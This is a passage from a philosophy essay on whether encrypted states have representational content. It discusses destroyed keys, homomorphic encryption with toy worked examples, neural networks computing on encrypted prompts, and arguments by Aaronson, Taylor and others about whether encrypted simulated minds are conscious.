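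Without a shortcut, trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. To a thief, all three files look similarly random. But the long letter can still be found in its short-key ciphertext, in a sense that isn't true of the pad ciphertext.

### Four things that can happen to the key

Suppose someone encrypts a 1,000-character letter with a 128-bit key. She may keep the key on her laptop, store it in a safe in another country, or destroy every copy. In a fourth case, there was never a letter or a key, and the file is the output of a random-number generator. The table shows whether the file represents a letter on each view, assuming that the letter itself has content.

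| Key | Historical consumer view | Present-day consumer view | Producer view | Structure alone | Relative to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the owner |
| Far away | Yes | Yes, if someone can still fetch it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone who can fetch it |
| Destroyed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No, except for an unlimited reader |
| Never made | No | No | No | Yes, and every other text of that length | No |

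When the owner has the key, all the views agree that the file represents the letter, at least for the owner, so this case supports neither side. Moving the key to another country changes little, because the owner can still fetch it, much as a student can recall "rat" after seeing the right category name. Some ciphers also let a program compute on the ciphertext while the key is elsewhere. The distant key would count only against a theory that required a reader to be in constant contact with the state, and consumer theorists don't require that.

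The relative and present-day views can be vague about whether the owner of an encrypted file has the means to read it. The key may be in the next room, at the bottom of the sea, or in the memory of someone who will probably never recall it. At some point we would stop saying that the owner has the means, but there is no obvious place to draw the line.

Destroying the key makes a bigger difference, because nobody will ever be able to read the file. Many people would say that it still contains the letter. That judgment counts against the present-day version of the consumer view. It fits the structural view, since the ciphertext still corresponds to the letter under a rule with a short description, but it fits the historical consumer view equally well. Encryption programs exist because decryption programs later turn their output back into something readable, and this file was produced by the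 same system, even though its own key is gone. Similarly, a pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

So the destroyed key is some evidence that content can remain after its last reader is gone, but not that a state could have had content if no reader had ever been involved.

The answer changes if the owner used a one-time pad because, as with the digit and the coin, only the ciphertext and key together ever determined the letter. On both the producer view and the historical consumer view, it therefore seems best to treat the pair as the vehicle and the destruction of the key as the destruction of half of it. The ciphertext DPU could equally be an encryption of YES or NAY, even if someone insists that it still has the function of recovering this letter because of how it was produced.

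The file that never had a key counts most clearly against the view that structure alone is enough for representational content. Let m′ be any text of the right length, such as the opening of *Hamlet*. If c is the random file, we can compute a key k′ = c XOR m′ that "decrypts" c into *Hamlet*. But we needed *Hamlet* to make k′, and we could have made a different key that produced a shopping list. Aaronson's objection to the chess-playing rock applies here too, because the key supplies the whole text and the file contributes nothing specific to it.

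There are so few 128-bit keys that almost certainly none would turn a random 1,000-letter file into sensible English. Someone who bases representation on structural correspondence could therefore count only correspondences that can be described briefly, and would then agree with everyone else that the random file represents nothing.

The views would also disagree if a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the same file as the owner's encrypted letter. An unlimited codebreaker could find the letter in both files. On the restricted structural view, both represent the letter. On the historical views, only the owner's does, because nobody wrote or encrypted anything to produce the other. The case is analogous to Swampman, and is unlikely to persuade people who weren't persuaded by that example.

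A burnt letter is a more useful comparison. If the laws of physics are reversible, as physicists generally suppose, the exact state of the ash, smoke and escaping light still determines the letter's text. Recovering the text is infeasible, as it is for the file whose key was destroyed. Yet few people would say that the smoke represents the letter, so determining the text in principle is not enough to explain why we say that the file still contains it. A more obvious difference is that people make encrypted files, but not smoke, in order to get letters back from them. I therefore think the historical consumer view explains our judgements about files better than the structural view does, though a defender of the structural view could reply that the file's relation to the letter is much simpler than the smoke's.

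### What an encrypted letter borrows

Even sound judgements about encrypted letters may not carry over to neural networks. The ciphertext gets its content from the letter, which gets its content from English and from what its author meant. Philosophers distinguish such *borrowed* (or *derived*) content from *original* content, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or conventions. Papineau's sentence about Elvis has borrowed content, and his regress argument implies that at least some states, perhaps in brains, have original content.

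Encryption can hide content or pass it on, but it doesn't show whether the original had any. Suppose engineers record a layer's activations, which vary with the tense of the input sentences but which nothing uses, then encrypt the recording and destroy the key. The ciphertext presumably represents the tenses only if the activations did, which is still in question.

An author's intention also helps to settle which of many facts a file is about. The ciphertext of a long letter determines how many vowels the letter has, but we say the file contains a letter, not a vowel count, because someone wrote a letter and wanted to keep it. An unused layer may have no such author. Engineers who deliberately train a unit to respond to tense come closest, and their purpose might help to settle what the unit is about.

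Our judgements are less steady when there is no intended reader. Suppose someone encrypts her diary with a key that the program deletes at once, so that nobody, including her, can ever read it. Some people would say that she has hidden the diary forever, and others that she has destroyed it. A historical theorist can still point to the general purpose of encryption programs. If she had instead used a one-way rule that people use only to make things unreadable, the theorist would have no such purpose to point to, and "destroyed" would seem the better word.

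A mouse's fear of a chamber doesn't depend on an author or a language, so if the memory trace has content, that content is original. But the mouse's brain still contained a working consumer for the trace, and light was enough to engage it. The encrypted letter can be beyond any feasible reading, but its content is borrowed from its author and language. To show that content can exist without any user, we would need a state that has original content and that nothing has ever been able to read, and neither amnesia nor encryption provides one.

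## Networks that compute on encrypted data, and the argument about encrypted minds

Some ciphers let a machine without the key compute on encrypted data, so that whoever holds the key can decrypt the right answer afterwards. Engineers can run neural networks this way, with layers passing one another activations that no one without the key can feasibly read. This is a harder test for consumer theories than an encrypted file that sits unused on a disk, because each later layer takes in the encrypted activations and computes on them.

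### Adding numbers without seeing them

A toy cipher for the numbers from 0 to 999 shows the principle. It encrypts a number by adding a random key from the same range and dropping any thousands. It decrypts by subtracting the key, then adding 1,000 if the result is negative. Suppose a client wants a server to calculate 2x + 3y, where x is 120 and y is 45, without learning either number.

| | x | y | 2x + 3y |
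|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden number | 120 | 45 | 375 |
| Key | 615 | 902 | 936 |
| Ciphertext | 735 | 947 | 311 |

The server receives only 735 and 947. It calculates 2 × 735 + 3 × 947 = 4,311, drops the thousands and returns 311. The client does the same calculation with the keys and gets 3,936, or 936 without the thousands. It subtracts 936 from 311 to get −625, then adds 1,000 to get 375, the right answer. A cipher is *homomorphic* if operations on ciphertexts produce a ciphertext of the right result, as they do here. A unit in a neural network starts by calculating a weighted sum of its inputs, so the server has in effect run part of a unit with weights 2 and 3.

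This cipher has two drawbacks. The client has to repeat the whole calculation on the keys, so she might as well have done it on the numbers. The cipher also can't multiply two hidden numbers, because

(x + k₁)(y + k₂) = xy + xk₂ + yk₁ + k₁k₂,

and the client can't subtract the middle terms unless she already knows x and y.

Another cipher avoids both problems. Its key is a secret odd number p, and it encrypts a bit m as c = m + 2r + pq, where r is a small random number and q a large one. The key holder decrypts c by dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). If p is 101, then 712 and 407 both encrypt 1, because they leave remainders of 5 and 3. Their product, 289,784, leaves a remainder of 15, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the product of the two bits. Their sum, 1,119, leaves 8, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the sum of the two bits if 1 + 1 counts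 as 0. Multiplying and adding bits in this way are the operations AND and XOR, and engineers can build any fixed-length computation out of them.

The remainders, called noise, grow with each step. If the server multiplies the product by a third encrypted 1 with a remainder of 7, the noise becomes 15 × 7 = 105. That is more than 101, so the remainder is 4 and the result wrongly decrypts to 0. In 2009 Craig Gentry solved this problem with a method called *bootstrapping*. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit with less noise, without exposing the bit or the key. A cipher that allows computations of any length is called *fully homomorphic*.

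Without their keys, the toy ciphertexts contain no information about the hidden numbers, as with a one-time pad. In practical systems, the ciphertexts and the public data the server needs usually determine the hidden numbers, but recovering those numbers is infeasible if the cipher is secure.

### From handwritten digits to a language model

CryptoNets, from 2016, was an early network that computed on encrypted data. According to *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2018), it had four hidden layers and identified encrypted handwritten digits with 99 percent accuracy. One prediction took 205 seconds, but the system could process many images at once, so it made about 59,000 predictions an hour. The method did not extend to deep networks, because every multiplication adds noise and requires larger ciphertexts.

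*nGraph-HE2* (2019) reports that a CryptoNets prediction took 250 seconds, and describes running the same network at 1,998 images a second with 98.95 percent accuracy. It also found that encrypting the data lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a network that classifies photographs, by an average of 0.0136 percentage points, or about seven images in 50,000. So the encrypted computation can match the ordinary one almost exactly.

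The main drawback is speed. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on encrypted prompts. Each token took a little under 100 seconds with a GPU, so a 100-token answer could take more than two hours. On ordinary processors, their system was 49 times as fast as one earlier system and 67 times as fast as another. Spreading the work over more GPUs does not always make it faster. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system's plans ran more slowly on eight GPUs than on four because the connections between the GPUs were too slow.

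In the system that Yu and colleagues built, the server has the model's weights unencrypted, while the client encrypts the prompt and decrypts the answer. Language models usually store some of the activations for each earlier token and use them to predict the next one. Here the server stores these activations as ciphertexts, adds to them as the answer grows, and computes on them without decryption. The model therefore has a working memory that the company running it can't read.

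### Do the later layers use what they can't reveal?

Suppose a model like this translates "She drove her car" into French. When the model runs without encryption, a middle layer encodes the tense, and later layers use that encoding to choose the verb. When it runs on ciphertexts, the same layers perform the corresponding operations, and the client decrypts a correct past-tense verb.

The encrypted network uses the tense correctly without putting it into readable form. Its later layers turn an encrypted tense into an encrypted verb, so an outsider who copied them would get only a verb that is just as hard to read. The network is therefore a counterexample to the earlier argument, which seemed to show that a system can't use a fact no outsider could feasibly read, because an outsider could copy any layer that extracts it.

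There is a good case for calling the later layers consumers. On Papineau's account, a state represents whatever condition makes the consumer's response succeed. The later layers respond to this state by producing a ciphertext of a past-tense verb, and the translation is right only if the original sentence was in the past tense. Misrepresented tense would also explain errors. If the hidden code were "past" for "She drives her car", the client would get the wrong verb.

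The server could steer the model without reading it. Adding a known number to a ciphertext adds it to the number it encrypts, so an engineer could add a "past" direction to the encrypted activations, much as Klerings and colleagues did with readable ones. This would change the verb in the output, but only the client could decrypt the output and see the change.

One objection is that the machine performs the same steps whatever the hidden values are. An ordinary program can do A if the sentence is in the past and B if it isn't. An encrypted program can't choose between them, since anyone watching could then work out the tense. Instead, it has to compute both A and B, and then

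s × A + (1 − s) × B,

where s is an encrypted 1 for the past and an encrypted 0 for the present. But this objection proves too much. Most ordinary networks also perform the same multiplications and additions for every input of a given length. The numbers differ from one input to the next, and so do the ciphertexts.

A better objection is that nothing acts on the tense until the client decrypts the answer. If the cipher is sound, no feasible test could distinguish the server's behaviour on past-tense sentences from its behaviour on present-tense ones. We would hesitate to say that a vervet responded to an eagle call if its behaviour after the call were just as hard to distinguish from its behaviour without one.

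This objection counts only against treating the later layers as consumers on their own. They can still be part of a consumer that includes the client, just as a vervet's optic nerve doesn't look up but is part of a system that does. So while the client has the key, a consumer theorist can say that the encrypted activations represent the tense. If she destroys the key halfway through the computation, the historical and present-day versions of the view differ on whether the activations still represent the tense, as they do for an encrypted file.

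During bootstrapping, the server runs the decryption procedure, but the output is another ciphertext. Bootstrapping therefore doesn't give the server a reader of its own, any more than the other steps do.

### What structure and history add

The structural view applies more naturally here than to pebbles or one-way codes. A homomorphic cipher preserves structure by definition, and the network gets the right answer because its operations preserve that structure. Given homomorphic ciphertexts of two objects' positions, a network can compute which object is further to the right, although the answer comes out encrypted. It can't reliably make this comparison with one-way codes. The homomorphic system seems to exploit a correspondence, as Shea requires, at least if the client counts as part of the system.

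However, the structure doesn't determine what the hidden numbers are. In the toy example, 735 and 947 are ciphertexts of 120 and 45. With the keys 734 and 945, they would be ciphertexts of 1 and 2. The server's answer of 311 would then decrypt to 8, which is again correct, because 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. Every other pair of numbers fits the ciphertexts equally well.

On producer theories, the numbers are 120 and 45 because those are the numbers the client encrypted. In the translation model, training gave the middle layer the function of responding to tense, and engineers added encryption so that the client could recover the result. That is a better reason to ascribe content than we had when engineers scrambled a code with a one-way rule and kept only the output. But it's better partly because someone is supposed to use the result.

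### A brain simulation with its key in another galaxy

Nobody supposes that the meaning of an encrypted translation matters to the server, but the case may be different if the encrypted program is a mind. *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk that Aaronson says no one should take seriously, presents a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. A computer runs a homomorphically encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only decryption key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Is the computer producing your consciousness?

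If it is, and the simulation believes there is a wall behind it, some of the computer's states have content that nobody nearby can read.

Aaronson explores a view on which the answer may be no, though he doesn't claim the view is correct. On this view, a conscious system must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into irreversible records. Those fluctuations wouldn't be encrypted, so they might leak information about the brain, and the thought experiment would no longer work as described.

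Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes a version, proposed by the physicist Daniel Gottesman, in which the reader is also encrypted. Alice has some encrypted emails but not the decryption key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the simulation with the public key, and lets it read the emails. If the simulation has experiences, it experiences reading the emails in plain English. But it can't tell anyone outside the encryption what they say, because extracting that information would be as hard as breaking the cipher.

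In the comments, Matt Leifer asks what would happen if everyone who wanted to know the answer were also encrypted. They could then talk to Alice. On the view that states represent only for a given reader, the emails would have content only for the encrypted people.

Vanessa Kosoy argues in the same comments that the encrypted Alice would experience nothing unless she knew the key or could break the cipher. On Kosoy's theory, the universe runs a program only if changing the program's output would change the universe's physical history. Kosoy judges this by what Alice knows about physics and mathematics. Alice can't predict how her choices would alter the ciphertexts, so they look random to her. But the ciphertexts do depend on her choices, whether or not she can work out how. Like the definition of usable information, Kosoy's theory builds in limits on computing power, and we would need a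 separate reason to think that such limits determine who has experiences.

### From a nearby key to no key

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if no key exists anywhere. The central part of her argument goes like this:

1. A digital computer can be conscious if it runs the right program, such as a brain simulation.
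2. Encrypting the program homomorphically doesn't remove the consciousness if the key is nearby.
3. Moving the key further away doesn't remove it either.
4. Nor does destroying the key once it is far away.
5. So an encrypted computation can be conscious without a key.

To support step 2, Taylor imagines a company that uses brain simulations as workers and encrypts them to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. The decrypted results might include papers about consciousness. She doubts that these were written without any consciousness, and compares the encryption to running a program on a virtual machine.

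For step 3, she moves the key a centimetre at a time. Either consciousness ends at one particular centimetre, or it fades gradually without affecting what the simulation does, and neither seems plausible. For step 4, she asks how your consciousness could depend on an event a light-year away that you can't observe. If the key were destroyed and someone later guessed it, consciousness would also have to disappear and then return.

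The argument depends mostly on step 2. The key plays no part in the computation until somebody decrypts the results, so if the computation is conscious while the key is nearby, it is hard to see why what happens to the key later should matter. For the same reason, someone who doubts that encrypted computations are conscious has no reason to make an exception when the key is nearby. They can say that the finished papers prove only that the computer did the right calculations, not that anyone experienced them. But denying that encrypted computations are conscious looks rather arbitrary to someone who already accepts that an unencrypted simulation would be.

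Step 4 is less convincing when applied to content instead of consciousness. A woman becomes a widow as soon as her husband dies, even if he is a light-year away, and no signal has to travel faster than light. If having content consists partly in a relation to someone who can read the state, destroying a distant key could end that content just as immediately. A present-day consumer theorist could therefore accept Taylor's argument about experience and still deny that a file whose key is gone represents a letter.

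In *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, an online discussion of Aaronson's talk, one commenter makes a similar case by imagining several office workers with encrypted simulations, one of whom gets his key wet in the bathroom and ruins it. The commenter concludes that the worker can no longer prove that his simulation is conscious, but that it probably still is. Another commenter thinks encrypted minds are conscious but count for less the longer their keys are.

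### Does the mind exceed physics?

Taylor draws a surprising conclusion. She assumes that the physical state of the universe fixes which minds exist and what they believe. But if an encrypted mind is conscious, nobody could work out its beliefs efficiently from that physical state, even with a quantum computer. In this sense, she says, the mind exceeds physics. She then asks whether the beliefs follow efficiently from reality as a whole, which might include more than physics, for example if our universe is a simulation. There are three possibilities:

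- **Path A.** They don't, so the mind exceeds reality as well as physics.
- **Path B.** They do, because reality has more computing power than physics. We could break the codes of creatures in a simple simulated world, and something outside our universe might be able to break ours.
- **Path C.** They do, because reality contains more information than physics, perhaps including high-level facts about minds.

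She finds path A the least intuitive because it seems to require an extra computation to produce the experience, with nowhere for that computation to happen. She therefore leans towards B or C, either of which would make strict physicalism false, but she says she doesn't know what to think.

J Bostock replies that path A is the most intuitive of the three. He sees no reason why knowing the physical state of his brain should let someone work out its contents efficiently. I think he is right. Physicalists claim that the physical facts settle the mental facts, not that anyone could quickly calculate the mental facts from the physical ones. Similarly, a one-way code f(X) settles whether X has an odd number of ones, even if nobody can efficiently work out the answer from f(X), and we don't conclude that the universe must contain a faster computer or a spare copy of X. The encrypted mind doesn't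 need an extra computation either, because the computer has already done all its thinking in encrypted form, and the only hard part is translating it for outsiders.

Bostock also suggests that decoding the mind may be easier than it looks if an observer can find the right high-level description of the computation. Taylor answers that encryption should make that description infeasible to find, which follows if the cipher is as secure as she assumes.

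Adele Lopez would leave consciousness out and ask about content instead. She imagines a simulated robot that uses its sensors to "know" facts about its simulated surroundings. She doubts that the computer's physical state uniquely determines what the robot knows, because many mappings could link the computer's states to the robot's. She thinks that in practice we can prefer mappings that a short program can compute. Taylor replies that she was mainly interested in beliefs anyway, and that her argument assumes there is a real mapping, whether or not anyone knows it.

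Lopez's suggestion works well for an encrypted robot. A program that contains the key is short compared with the robot's data, and it runs fast. Unlike the translator that turned a rock's states into chess moves, this program only has to decrypt. It still exists mathematically after everyone has lost the key, so the mapping is still a good one, even though nobody could feasibly find it.

A historical theorist could avoid all three paths. Someone who knew the universe's whole past would know how the key was made, and could use the key to decrypt the mind. Taylor considers this, but she doubts that a mind's present state can depend directly on distant events that make no difference now. On Millikan's account, content can depend on such events, which is why Swampman has no content. It is easier to accept that content depends on them than that pain does.

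### One ciphertext with two meanings

In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach start from similar ideas but reach the opposite conclusion. Their toy cipher encrypts a bit by adding a multiple of the key and decrypts it by taking the remainder after division by the key. With the keys 3 and 5, four numbers are enough to encrypt any two messages at once, one under each key.

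| Ciphertext | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which decrypts to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5. Both answers are right, because 1 AND 1 is 1, while 0 AND 1 is 0. Wegloop and Vach give a longer example in which one calculation on nine ciphertexts produces −1,223,600,000. That number decrypts to 1 with one key and 0 with the other, and each is the correct output for the message its key reveals.

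They then imagine a program that responds to videos exactly as a certain person would. One key decrypts its input to a video of someone asking "What is your name?", and the other decrypts the same input to a video of a cat playing with yarn. Suppose that anything that behaves as the person does has the same experiences. The computation should then produce the experience of being asked a question under the first key and of watching a cat under the second. But the computer does the same thing in both cases. If the experience depends only on the computation, a single experience would have to be both of these, so Wegloop and Vach reject the original assumption.

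They consider the obvious reply that the computer produces both, but object that it is far too permissive. On that view, with a suitable mapping, the movements of sand in a shaken box could also count as a simulation of a person, so a computer could never produce one particular experience.

But the two cases are different. Someone deliberately put both videos into the ciphertext. Each number in the table records two bits, and each multiplication operates on both, so the computer is in effect running two programs side by side. With the sand, as with Putnam's rock, the computation comes from the mapping. So we can accept two experiences in the computer without accepting any in the sand.

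Wegloop and Vach also consider whether the experience could depend on how the ciphertext was made. They answer that a random-number generator might produce the same ciphertext, and that it would then be unclear which copy produces which experience. That would make it hard to know what we had simulated, but the simulation could still be possible. A producer theorist would already expect the ciphertext's history to matter.

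They point out that their cipher isn't necessarily secure. In a practical system, the server uses public data tied to one key, and a different key would almost certainly turn the results into noise. So the example doesn't show that the encrypted minds in Taylor's argument are ambiguous, but it does show that a ciphertext and all the operations on it can fit two messages equally well. This suits the view that content is relative to a reader. On that view, the ciphertext represents a question to whoever has one key and a cat to whoever has the other.

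The dispute bears on how we should treat simulations. If Wegloop and Vach are right, a simulation that appears to suffer may be ethically equivalent to one that appears happy. But they don't conclude that running either is harmless. They warn that people tend to believe that actions useful to them cause no suffering, and that it may sometimes be best to treat a simulation as though it felt what it appears to feel. Aaronson explores a view on which a computer that pleaded for its life might not be conscious. He asks what it would mean to kill such a system if we could always restore it from a backup.

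### Experience as the source of content

Some philosophers think mental states ultimately get their content from experience, a view called *phenomenal intentionality*. On this view, an experience of a red square is about a red square because of what it is like to have that experience. Other mental states, such as a belief about the wall behind you, get their content from their connections with experience. Whether anyone else can read the brain state involved would make no difference to its content.

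If Taylor is right that an encrypted mind is conscious, this view implies that the mind's experiences have definite content even if the key is permanently lost. That would be a clear case of content that is infeasible to read from outside. But the view doesn't settle which physical systems are conscious, so it isn't enough by itself to determine whether the computer in the ambiguous case has one experience, two or none.

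This view gives little support to the idea that an unused layer in an ordinary network has content. We have no particular reason to think that a direction in a language model's activations has experiences. If it doesn't, then on this view it has at most the content that a researcher gives it by interpreting it. The same applies to many states that cognitive scientists say have content, such as those that detect edges in early vision. A defender of the view has to say that these states have content only in a secondary sense, which not everyone will accept.

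An encrypted mind would also use its own content. The simulated brain's belief about the wall affects what it does next inside the simulation, and the encrypted Alice acts on what she reads. A consumer theorist can therefore accept that such a mind has beliefs. But if encrypted processes can be consumers in a brain whose key is gone, the translation model's later layers can't be ruled out as consumers merely because nobody can decrypt their output. Someone who thinks that nothing in the model uses the tense until the client decrypts it should have the same doubt about the encrypted brain, or explain what the brain has that the layers lack.
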